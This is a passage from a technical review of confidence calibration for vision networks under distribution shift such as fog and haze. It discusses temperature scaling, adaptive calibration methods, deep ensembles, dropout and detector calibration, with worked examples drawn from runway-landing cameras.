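
$$\hat{q} = \max_k \, \text{softmax}(z/T)_k.$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. At very high temperatures, all classes get nearly the same probability, while at temperatures near zero, the leading class gets a probability of almost 1. The predicted class does not change, so accuracy stays the same.

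To choose $T$, engineers minimise the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on $n$ held-out images with logits $z_i$ and true classes $y_i$:

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0} \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \, \text{softmax}(z_i/T)_{y_i}.$$

Mistakes on the held-out images make oversized logits expensive, which pushes the temperature up.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that this loss has a single minimum as long as the network gets at least one held-out image wrong, so almost any search method will find it. If the network makes no mistakes, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the corrected network becomes 100% confident in every prediction. This could easily happen with a good runway classifier and a small set of images, since a network that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 100 independent images. Mattei and Loureiro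 suggest keeping $T$ at 1 or above so that the correction cannot raise confidence. But this would also block the right correction for an underconfident network, such as the ConvNeXt that Hekler and colleagues tested.

Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with more flexible corrections. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.165 to 0.013. Isotonic regression, which maps old confidence to new with a step function that never decreases, cut it to 0.050. Matrix scaling replaces each logit with a weighted sum of all the logits plus an offset. With CIFAR-100's 100 classes, it has 10,100 parameters, too many for 5,000 held-out images, and the ECE rose to 0.255. Mattei and Loureiro have since proved that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes the predicted class.

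These results all rest on an assumption that Guo and colleagues state openly: the training, held-out and test images come from the same distribution.

### Clear images and fog need different temperatures

Take a classifier that only has to tell runways from taxiways. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the margin $m$ by which the larger logit leads the smaller one, and equals $1/(1+e^{-m/T})$. Suppose the network produces a margin of 4 on 100 clear images, of which it gets 88 right, and on 100 foggy images, of which it gets 73 right:

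| Temperature | Confidence | NLL on clear images (88% right) | NLL on foggy images (73% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The clear images need a temperature of 2 and the foggy ones need 4. If engineers fit the temperature on clear images and freeze it at 2, the network will report a confidence of 0.88 in fog, 15 percentage points too high. Their held-out images would give no hint of this, because the network is perfectly calibrated on them. (Real fog would probably shrink the margin as well, but even a margin of 3 gives a confidence of 0.82 at this temperature.)

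Adding foggy images to the held-out set spreads the error across both conditions without removing it. With equal numbers of clear and foggy images, the best temperature is about 2.8 and gives a confidence of 0.805, which is 7.5 percentage points too low in clear weather and 7.5 too high in fog.

Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, explain the problem using the ratio of wrong to right predictions, which they call a dataset's difficulty. Wrong predictions add much more to the NLL than correct ones, which add close to zero, so the best temperature depends on how many of each the set contains. In the example, the difficulty is 0.14 for the clear images and 0.37 for the foggy ones. When Zou and colleagues resampled a calibration set to make it easier or harder than the test set, calibration got worse in both cases. This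 fits the earlier finding by Minderer and colleagues that most networks need a higher temperature as corruption gets stronger.

A frozen temperature can also make a network much too cautious. In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues (2026) fitted corrections for two search-and-rescue vision models on simulated images and applied them unchanged to photographs of the real arena. This worked well for a terrain classifier, whose ECE on the photographs fell from 0.403 to 0.067. The other model, a version of YOLO that labels individual pixels, was right on only 54% of the scored pixels in simulation, and its fitted temperature was 19. On the photographs it labelled just 1% of all pixels, but it was right on 98.5% of those that were scored. Its confidence there was already close to 1, and dividing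 the logits by 19 raised the ECE from 0.035 to 0.642, which implies an average confidence of only about 0.34.

The test covered one arena and 72 real images, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But Dario and colleagues also trained their runway detector on synthetic images, and a temperature fitted on those could be too high or too low for a real camera.

### Rescaling a single score changes no alerts

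Some hazard detectors output a single logit $z$ for each hazard, such as a vehicle on the runway, and turn it into a score with the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. After temperature scaling, the score is $\sigma(z/T)$. A larger logit gets a higher score at every temperature, so the score rises above a threshold $\theta$ exactly when

$$z > T \ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}.$$

Engineers who introduce a temperature can therefore move the threshold so that the cut-off for $z$ stays where it was. For example, a threshold of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, or a threshold of 0.75:

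| Logit | Original score | Alert above 0.9? | Score at $T=2$ | Alert above 0.75? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | no | 0.62 | no |
| 2 | 0.88 | no | 0.73 | no |
| 3 | 0.95 | yes | 0.82 | yes |

The same images raise alerts before and after the correction, so the system misses the same vehicles and gives the same false alerts, in clear weather and in fog. Platt scaling, an older method, also adds an offset. Its score is $\sigma(az+b)$, and it has the same property whenever $a$ is positive. Isotonic regression can turn neighbouring scores into ties but never reverses their order.

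Calibration affects alerts if the threshold is set without reference to the data. A safety analysis might call for an alert whenever the probability of a vehicle exceeds 20%, and comparing the score with 0.2 meets that requirement only if the score is a calibrated probability. Raising the temperature without moving the threshold also changes the alerts, because it moves scores towards 0.5. A threshold of 0.9 would then produce fewer hazard alerts, and a threshold of 0.2 would produce more. For example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 moves the score for a logit of −2 from 0.12 to 0.27, which is above the 0.2 threshold.

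The argument fails for the confidence of a network with three or more classes, because this depends on more than one margin. Suppose the network compares runway, taxiway and other:

| Image | Logits | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=2$ | Confidence at $T=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0, 0 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| B | 2, 0, −6 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

In image A, the logit for runway is 3 higher than the logits for both other classes. In image B, it is only 2 higher than the logit for taxiway, but "other" has almost no probability. Raising the temperature shifts probability to two classes in A and mainly to one in B, so A's confidence falls faster. At a temperature of 1, an alert for confidence below 0.9 is raised for B but not for A. At a temperature of 2, no threshold can flag B without also flagging A, because B now has the higher confidence. The proof by Mattei and Loureiro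 covers only the order of the classes within one image, so the order of the images by confidence can still change.

The new order may be better or worse, depending on which kind of image the network gets wrong more often. The fitting procedure does not optimize the order, so any improvement in ranking is a side effect.

### Corrections designed for changed conditions

Researchers have tried to keep post-hoc calibration effective under distribution shift, either by changing the images used to fit the correction or by letting the correction vary during use. Each method relies on some assumption about the shift.

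Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, added random noise to the held-out images before fitting the correction. They used ten noise levels, chosen so that accuracy fell steadily from normal to random guessing. This assumes that noise can stand in for unforeseen shifts. They tested the assumption on images altered in 28 other ways, such as fog, blur and rotation, and on a set of photographs with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds.

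With isotonic regression, fitting on the noisy images reduced the average ECE under shift for all seven ImageNet networks, for example from 0.142 to 0.037 for a 50-layer ResNet. With temperature scaling, five networks improved, the ResNet hardly changed (0.049 to 0.050), and VGG19, an older network, got worse (0.045 to 0.093). On clean images, temperature scaling fitted on the noisy images left the networks about as badly calibrated as no correction, whereas isotonic regression kept most of its benefit. Tomani and colleagues suggest that a single temperature cannot describe the whole range from clean to unrecognisable images. Isotonic regression fits a step function, which can adjust high and low confidence differently, and this helps if degraded images tend to have lower confidence.

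Zou and colleagues let the correction depend on the test images. They fit one correction on the ordinary calibration set and another on a very hard subset with ten wrong predictions for every right one. Then they mix the two, giving the ordinary correction the weight

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{average confidence on the new images}}{\text{average confidence on the calibration images}}.$$

Mixing needs no labels for the new images. With temperature scaling and a 152-layer ResNet, it lowered the ECE on black-and-white sketches from 0.158 to 0.104 and hardly changed calibration on ordinary images. Its advantage over fitting on noisy images was clearest under mild shift. On one of the new collections of ordinary photographs, with a correction based on smooth curves, fitting on noisy images raised the ECE from 0.013 to 0.093, while mixing lowered it slightly to 0.011.

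However, the weight depends on average confidence, which usually falls less than accuracy does. If average confidence drops from 0.90 in clear weather to 0.80 in haze, the ordinary correction still has a weight of 0.89, however far accuracy has fallen. On photographs selected because another network had misclassified them, mixing lowered the ECE only from 0.426 to 0.381. The method also needs a batch of images to average over. During an approach, the camera records many frames of the same runway in the same weather, so the average would reflect little beyond the conditions of that approach, and it would be unreliable in the first few seconds.

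Other methods choose a temperature for each image. Density-aware calibration, described in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (Tomani, Waseda and colleagues, 2023), measures how far an image's features lie from those of its nearest neighbours at several layers of the network, and adjusts the temperature accordingly. It assumes that unreliable predictions come from images with unusual features. This may not hold for networks like the satellite-image encoders that Lehmann and colleagues tested, whose features changed relatively little under corruption while their accuracy collapsed.

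Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, use the energy of the logits instead,

$$E(z) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Energy captures the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 2, 0 and −1, but their energies are −3.17 and −2.17. The method fits one bell curve to the energies of correctly classified calibration images, and another to those of misclassified images and photographs unrelated to the task. It starts from an ordinary fitted temperature, then lowers it for images whose energy is typical of the first group and raises it for images whose energy is typical of the second. If mistakes in fog have energies similar to those of correct predictions in clear weather, the method will lower the temperature when it should raise it.

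Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling (QaTS) needs only the confidence. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, set the temperature of image $x$ to

$$T(x) = a\,\bigl(1 - q(x)\bigr) + b,$$

where $q(x)$ is the share of calibration images with the same or lower confidence, and $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers fitted on the calibration set. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, an image more confident than 90% of the calibration images gets a temperature of 1.2, and one more confident than only 10% gets 2.8.

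They fitted the corrections for a vision transformer on clean CIFAR-100 images and then tested it on corrupted ones. The table gives the ECE, averaged over 15 kinds of corruption:

| Corruption severity | No correction | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | QaTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.108 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.138 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.168 | 0.144 | 0.042 |
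| 3 | 0.226 | 0.199 | 0.156 | 0.054 |
| 4 | 0.267 | 0.236 | 0.175 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 0.330 | 0.293 | 0.206 | 0.099 |

QaTS has by far the lowest calibration error at every severity, though its error still more than quadruples between clean images and the strongest corruption. Part of its lead over temperature scaling is not due to shift, because temperature scaling already had an unusually high ECE of 0.094 on clean images. Guo and colleagues got 0.013 on the same dataset with a different network.

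Chakraborty and colleagues argue that QaTS handles shift because corruption changes confidence levels more than it changes how images rank by confidence. But $q(x)$ compares each new image's confidence with the original calibration set, so the temperature depends only on that confidence. A hazy image and a clear one that both have a confidence of 0.95 get the same temperature. The method therefore seems to benefit from whatever drop in confidence the corruption causes, and it can do little about mistakes whose confidence stays high.

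For a two-class score, QaTS also leaves every alert unchanged once engineers move the threshold to match, because a more confident image always gets a lower temperature and so keeps its rank. A correction can improve the ranking of such scores only if it uses information that the score doesn't contain, such as the weather or the network's internal features. Suppose a foggy image has a logit of 3 and a clear one a logit of 2. With temperatures of 4 for fog and 2 for clear weather, their scores become 0.68 and 0.73, and the clear image now ranks higher.

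### A comparison on natural shifts

Most of these methods were first shown to work on artificial corruptions. In their study of 420 models, Roschewitz and colleagues tested the methods on natural shifts, such as mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different stains and wildlife photographs from new places. They combined five training methods with ten post-hoc corrections.

Adding unrelated images to the calibration set helped most. The researchers added about one photograph of a surface texture for every ten calibration images, labeled each photograph with equal probability for every class, and fitted the correction on the combined set. For single models, corrections fitted this way had the lowest calibration error under shift on all eight tasks, by both ECE and Brier score. The textures helped with medical scans as well as ordinary photographs, so they did not need to resemble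 the task's images.

The more specialised methods gave no reliable further gain. Energy-based temperature scaling normally uses unrelated images, so Roschewitz and colleagues gave the simpler corrections the same images. Plain temperature scaling then did at least as well, and the corrections did not differ significantly. Density-aware calibration clearly helped on mammograms, made some corrections worse on tissue slides, and had little effect on many other tasks. After post-hoc correction, the choice of training method also no longer mattered much, as no special training loss consistently beat the standard one.

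Models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift to begin with, but post-hoc correction still helped them. Temperature scaling with texture images gave them the best balance between ordinary and shifted images on six of the eight tasks. (For ensembles, the texture images often made calibration worse.)

With temperature scaling, pictures of textures improve calibration on mammograms only by changing one number, the temperature. Suppose engineers add ten textures to the 100 clear images from the earlier example, and the network also gives the textures a margin of 4. Each texture counts as half right, so the best confidence is (88 + 5)/110 = 0.845, and the temperature rises from 2 to about 2.35. The textures contain no information about fog, but adding them lowers confidence everywhere, which helps if the shift would otherwise have left the network overconfident.

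### The cost in normal conditions

The same change makes the network underconfident in clear weather. In the example, confidence on clear images goes from exact to 3.5 percentage points too low, while confidence on foggy images goes from 15 points too high to 11.5. Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off on five of their eight tasks. Corrections fitted with texture images sometimes had a much higher ECE on ordinary test images than the same corrections fitted without them.

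Aircraft fly mostly in normal conditions, so a small error there affects many more approaches than a large error in fog. If the gap between confidence and accuracy is measured separately for clear and foggy images and then averaged over all images, the higher temperature reduces the average in this example only when more than half the images are foggy. If the gaps are squared before averaging, as in the reliability part of the Brier score, the higher temperature reduces the average when more than about 12% of images are foggy, because squaring gives large errors more weight. Neither average accounts for the possibility that an overconfident output in fog is more dangerous than an underconfident one in clear weather.

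Whether the higher temperature causes extra alerts on clear images depends on how engineers set the threshold. Suppose a low-confidence alert goes off below 0.85. At a temperature of 2, the clear images in the example have a confidence of 0.88 and raise no alerts. At 2.35, their confidence is 0.845 and they all raise alerts, although the network is no less accurate. Engineers could avoid this by choosing a new threshold for the corrected scores. But with only two classes, that would also restore the original alerts in fog, so the correction would not change which images raise alerts. The higher temperature matters mainly where other software or people use the score as a probability, for example to combine the camera with another sensor.

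The operational design domain (ODD) also affects the choice of temperature. Dario and colleagues' ODD for their runway detector excludes fog, so raising the temperature to suit fog would worsen calibration in permitted conditions to improve it where the detector should not be used. The case for a higher temperature is stronger for shifts that the ODD allows but the calibration images may lack, such as a low sun.

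Fitting a separate temperature for each condition would avoid the compromise of using one for all of them. Roschewitz and colleagues consider it highly impractical to require calibration images from several domains that reliably cover the shifts a network will encounter. This may be easier in aviation, since crews receive visibility reports and aircraft systems can calculate the sun's position. Engineers would still need enough labelled images to fit each temperature, and weather reports would not help identify other shifts, such as a dirty lens.

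## Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several separately trained networks and is less confident on images where they disagree. This disagreement adds information about the image, which rescaling one network's scores does not. In the benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles stayed better calibrated than the other methods on strongly corrupted images, although their calibration also got worse. But other researchers have found that averaging well-calibrated networks can produce a badly calibrated ensemble. Networks trained on the same images can also all be wrong about the same new image.

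### Averaging several networks

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed using ensembles to get better probabilities in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Researchers had long used ensembles to improve accuracy. The method trains $M$ copies of one architecture, and they recommend five. Each copy trains on the full training set but starts from different random weights and processes the images in a different order. Training each copy on its own random resample made the results worse, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct images.

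In use, every network processes the image, and the ensemble averages their probabilities for each class $k$:

$$\bar{p}_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}.$$

Suppose five networks estimate the probability that a patch shows a runway as 0.95, 0.90, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.40. The ensemble averages these values and predicts "runway" with a confidence of 0.63, while the first network alone would have reported 0.95.

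The third and fifth networks actually predict "not runway", with confidences of 0.70 and 0.60. The five networks therefore have an average confidence of 0.75 in their own predictions, 0.12 more than the ensemble has in its prediction. This holds in general:

$$\max_k \bar{p}_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_k^{(m)}.$$

An ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average. It is equally confident when all members favour the same class, and less confident when they favour different classes.

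Averaging can also change which images raise alerts by reordering their scores, which temperature scaling cannot do for a two-class score. Suppose the patch above is hazy, and all five networks give a clear patch 0.90. The first network scores the hazy patch higher than the clear one (0.95 against 0.90), but the ensemble scores it much lower (0.63 against 0.90).

For landing systems that output points on the runway with a predicted spread, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' method averages the positions predicted by several networks. The ensemble's variance is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their positions, so disagreement between the networks increases the spread. If five networks place a runway corner at pixel columns 412, 415, 409, 430 and 414, each with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, the ensemble places it at column 416 with a variance of 9 + 53.2 = 62.2,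 or a standard deviation of 7.9 pixels.

### Errors that all members share

Suppose all five networks in an ensemble give a taxiway in low sun a 0.95 probability of being a runway. The ensemble's confidence is also 0.95, and no disagreement reveals the mistake. The networks have the same architecture and learned from the same images. If none of those images had a low sun, training from different random initial weights does not make up for the missing examples.

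Shared errors undermine the usual argument for redundancy. If five networks were each wrong on 10% of images and their errors were independent, all five would be wrong on only one image in 100,000. Suppose instead that 5% of images are hazy and all five networks are wrong on the same half of those, while on clear images each is wrong 8% of the time, independently of the others. Each network is still wrong on about 10% of all images, but all five are wrong on about one image in 40.

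Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and then tested it on letters. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, trained ensembles on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and sorted the test images by their distance from the training images, using features from a separately trained network. The ensembles became less confident as the distance grew, but their accuracy fell faster, so they shifted towards overconfidence.

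Lehmann and colleagues found that deep ensembles could not make up for the calibration lost under corruption on satellite and aerial images. They trained only the last layer, so the members of an ensemble probably differed only there. If cloud removes the useful information from the encoder's features, all the members lose it. An ensemble of fully separate networks might have done better. Lehmann and colleagues also tried replacing the last stage with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can become less certain away from its training data. This roughly halved the expected calibration error (ECE) under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

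### How much disagreement adds

Even when members do disagree, their disagreement may add little to what a single network's confidence already shows. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, measure uncertainty as $U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, which is zero when one class has all the probability. An ensemble's uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

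$$U(\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} U\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr)}_{\text{members' own uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \text{Var}_m\bigl(p_k^{(m)}\bigr)}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

For the patch with probabilities from 0.30 to 0.95, this gives 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47.

Abe and colleagues trained ensembles of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. Ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary ones. But among images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, disagreement was almost the same for shifted and ordinary images. Disagreement rose under shift because the individual networks became less certain. This result suggests that if haze leaves every network confident, the networks will also mostly agree.

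Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four 18-layer ResNets with one wider network of about the same accuracy. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. The ensemble and the wider network also improved on a single small network for mostly the same images. This result is consistent with the failure of Ovadia and colleagues' wider networks, because those were no more accurate than the originals under medium or strong corruption, whereas Abe and colleagues chose a large network that already matched the ensemble. An ensemble seems to help because it is a better model, and one larger network can sometimes be just as good, though Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training such a network is not always straightforward.

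Ensembles that mixed architectures were also no more robust under shift than single networks that performed equally well on ordinary images. Abe and colleagues tested this by forming groups of four from 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks, matching the members by accuracy.

It may matter more that members rely on different cues. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, combined a normally trained model with one trained to avoid cues that might not hold elsewhere. Over 11 datasets with natural shifts, the average accuracy was:

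| Model | Ordinary data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Both, calibrated and averaged | 90.3% | 74.5% |

Their analysis shows that this works when a network loses confidence as its cue disappears. Suppose one network relies on runway markings and the other on the shape of the pavement. If snow hides the markings, the first network's confidence should drop, and the second will largely determine the result. But if a closed runway or a road has similar markings, the first network will be wrong with high confidence and shift the average toward its error. In tests where a cue pointed to the wrong class, Kumar and colleagues found that the combined model's accuracy was between those of the two individual models.

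### Why averaging can make calibration worse

Averaging makes predictions less confident and usually more accurate. Both changes help if the members are overconfident, and both hurt if they are already calibrated. Rahaman and Thiery demonstrated this with ResNets trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, uncorrected | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
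| Ensemble of these | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each temperature-scaled | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of these | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 |
| Ensemble, temperature-scaled after averaging | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 |

Because the individual networks were calibrated, their average confidence must have been about 0.71, close to their accuracy. Their ensemble was right 78.4% of the time but underconfident, and its ECE of 0.132 implies an average confidence of about 0.65. So more than half of the ensemble's calibration error came from the gain in accuracy, and the rest came from the drop in confidence.

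Rahaman and Thiery also prove that this must happen with two classes. They define a score, DC, that is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. If $p$ is the predicted probability of one class and $Y$ is 1 when that class is correct and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-p)^2 - p(1-p)\bigr].$$

With equal weights, their result for an ensemble can be written as

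$$\text{DC}(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\text{DC}\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{Var}_m\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr)\bigr].$$

If every member is calibrated, the first term is zero. The ensemble is then underconfident as soon as two members give different probabilities.

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, reach a similar conclusion for any number of classes. An ensemble cannot be more confident than its members are on average. If the members and the ensemble are all calibrated, meaning that the average confidence of each matches its accuracy, then the ensemble cannot be more accurate than its members are on average either. In practice ensembles usually are more accurate, so an ensemble of calibrated members is normally underconfident. Wu and Gales confirmed this on CIFAR-100 with three types of network.

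ECE alone can be misleading about ensembles, as it can on Criteo's advertising data. In one of Rahaman and Thiery's tests, increasing the number of networks from one to 15 raised the ECE from 0.073 to 0.139 but lowered the Brier score from 0.464 to 0.432.

### Calibrating before or after averaging

An invented example reconciles these results with the good performance of ensembles under shift. The members are calibrated in clear weather. The last column shows what happens if engineers then fit a temperature to the ensemble in clear weather, treating every image in a condition as having the average confidence and assuming two classes:

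| Conditions | Members: accuracy, confidence (gap) | Ensemble: accuracy, confidence (gap) | Ensemble after temperature scaling: confidence (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90, 0.90 (0) | 0.92, 0.87 (−0.05) | 0.92 (0) |
| Light haze | 0.78, 0.86 (+0.08) | 0.81, 0.81 (0) | 0.87 (+0.06) |
| Heavy haze | 0.55, 0.78 (+0.23) | 0.59, 0.71 (+0.12) | 0.76 (+0.17) |

The ensemble is underconfident in clear weather. Light haze cancels this error, as it did for the underconfident single networks described earlier. Heavy haze makes the ensemble overconfident, but less so than its members. Temperature scaling after averaging removes the underconfidence in clear weather, but it also removes some of the ensemble's protection against overconfidence in haze.

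Roschewitz and colleagues found this pattern on natural shifts. For each of their eight tasks, they built ensembles from random groups of three already trained models and applied post-hoc calibration either to each model before averaging or to the averaged probabilities. With either approach, ensembles were better calibrated under shift than single models. Temperature scaling before averaging consistently gave a lower ECE on shifted images than scaling afterwards, though scaling afterwards gave a lower ECE on unshifted images in five of the eight tasks. Ensembles of models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were much better calibrated than ensembles of models trained from scratch.

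The texture photographs that had helped single models often worsened the calibration of ensembles, probably because averaging and the textures both lower confidence. Calibration worsened on shifted mammograms, retina photographs and tissue slides, and even more on ordinary images. If the textures lowered the ensemble's confidence in the example by another 0.03, the gap would widen to −0.08 in clear weather and −0.03 in light haze, and would shrink only in heavy haze.

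An ensemble doesn't always improve calibration under shift. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. On test images with added noise, single networks had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.066, while their ensemble had an ECE of 0.151. Temperature scaling after averaging reduced the ensemble's ECE to 0.017. Whether it is better to apply temperature scaling before or after averaging therefore depends on how overconfident the members become under shift, which engineers cannot determine from clear images.

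Calibrating members before averaging them also helps when some are more overconfident than others. Suppose one network wrongly gives a taxiway a 0.99 probability of being a runway, and another correctly gives it 0.20. The average is 0.595, so the ensemble predicts "runway". If calibration lowers the first probability to 0.70, the average becomes 0.45 and the prediction is correct. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues first calibrated their two models, using only ordinary data.

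As the example shows, scaling before averaging can change the predicted class, whereas scaling the averaged probabilities cannot (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025, *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*). Accuracy changed by at most 0.04 percentage points in Wu and Gales's tests, but engineers who scale the members would still need to recheck the ensemble's accuracy.

### Monte Carlo dropout

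Monte Carlo dropout, one of the methods in Ovadia and colleagues' benchmark, imitates an ensemble by averaging several runs of one network with different units switched off each time. Engineers train and store only one network, instead of the several that a deep ensemble requires.

Monte Carlo dropout is not necessarily faster in use than a deep ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues averaged 128 runs per image for dropout on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, compared with ten for their ensembles. With dropout, the confidence score also varies slightly each time the same image is processed, so an image near an alert threshold could raise an alert one time and not another. Choosing in advance which units to drop in each run would prevent this.

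Dropout runs share most of their weights, so they may also share more errors than separate networks do. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested digit-trained networks on letters, dropout gave confident wrong answers more often than deep ensembles did. Averaging can make dropout underconfident too. In Rahaman and Thiery's tests with mixup on CIFAR-100, averaging the runs raised the ECE from 0.049 to 0.091.

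### Cost on an aircraft

An ensemble of $M$ networks needs about $M$ times the computation and storage of one network, both in training and in use. Most of the benefit comes from the first few members, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' results on ImageNet show:

| Networks | Error rate | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
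| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

On both measures, five networks achieve 88% of the improvement that ten achieve. These results are for ordinary test images, but Ovadia and colleagues also found that five networks gave most of the gain when they tried up to 50 on CIFAR-10.

On an aircraft, the time available for each frame is likely to limit the number of networks in the ensemble. If a camera delivers 20 frames a second, the system has 50 milliseconds per frame. If one network takes 15 milliseconds, three running one after another just fit at 45 milliseconds, but five would take 75. Five processors could run five networks in parallel, but they would add weight, heat and power consumption. The system could also process every second frame, but it would then respond more slowly to a vehicle entering the runway.

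Smaller members would fit more easily, but each would probably be less accurate. Where memory is limited, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the ensemble's averaged probabilities. But the distilled network learns how the ensemble behaves on the images used for distillation, so it may not become less confident in fog, even if the original networks would have disagreed there.

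Fredsgaard and Schmidt describe ensemble designs that save computation or storage by sharing parameters. In BatchEnsemble, the members share most of their weights, while MIMO trains several sub-models inside one network. Abe and colleagues tested both, along with Monte Carlo dropout, and found none of them more robust under shift than a single network with the same performance on ordinary images. Engineers with a fixed amount of computing power would therefore do well to compare an ensemble with one larger network before choosing the ensemble.

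## Object detectors and runway-landing cameras

Most of the measurements so far come from classifiers, which give one answer per image. Landing cameras use networks that output boxes or points, which changes what calibration means and how to check it. On driving images, researchers have measured detector calibration in fog, rain and darkness, and found anything from almost no change to a large loss. The three runway studies described below measured either errors on degraded images or calibration on ordinary ones, so none measured calibration under changed conditions.

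### What a detector's score has to cover

A detector's box is correct only if it has the right class and overlaps the true box closely enough, so its score has to reflect both class and position. Fog can affect these separately, so a detector may still recognise a hazy runway easily but misplace the far end of the box.

The usual overlap rule is also stricter for small boxes. Suppose a detector places its box one pixel too high:

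| Runway in the image | Shared area | Combined area | Overlap | Correct at 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far away, 20 × 4 pixels | 60 | 100 | 0.60 | no |
| Close, 200 × 40 pixels | 7,800 | 8,200 | 0.95 | yes |

The same error makes the distant box wrong but hardly affects the close one, so calibration can change during an approach even if the weather doesn't. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a study of tiny people in infrared drone images, argues that overlap is an unreliable test of correctness for such small objects, and trains its detector with a measure that does not depend on size.

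Another option is to drop the pass mark. *Beyond Classification* (2023) describes a form of calibration in which the score should equal the overlap, so the distant box above should score 0.60. It also reports that the detector FCOS was better calibrated than the detector RetinaNet on medium-sized objects, although the two were equally accurate on them.

*Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) keeps the overlap threshold for counting a box as correct, but bins boxes by position and size as well as by score. The resulting measure, detection ECE, can show that a detector is overconfident about distant runways and underconfident about close ones, errors that may cancel out in ordinary ECE. But it needs a lot of data, because five bins each for score, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height make 3,125 in total. A test set of 1,458 boxes, one for each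 of Dario and colleagues' validation images, would leave more than half of them empty.

### Missed objects and discarded boxes

If a detector misses a runway completely, there is no box and no score, so ECE ignores the mistake. Suppose a detector looks at 100 images with one runway each, and every box it outputs has a score of 0.9:

| Conditions | Boxes | Correct boxes | ECE | Runways missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
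| Clear | 90 | 81 | 0 | 19 |
| Fog | 40 | 36 | 0 | 64 |

The detector is perfectly calibrated in both conditions, but in fog it misses almost two thirds of the runways.

Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*, count each missed object as a prediction of "background" with 100% confidence. A simplified version for the example gives each missed runway a score of 0, even though the runway was there. The average squared error then rises from 0.25 in clear weather to 0.65 in fog.

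Discarding boxes also affects calibration. Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions and then classifies them, often finds the same object several times. A filter called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and removes the others that overlap it. Huseljic and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on photographs of elephants and giraffes. Its probabilities for the two animals were too low before filtering and too high afterwards.

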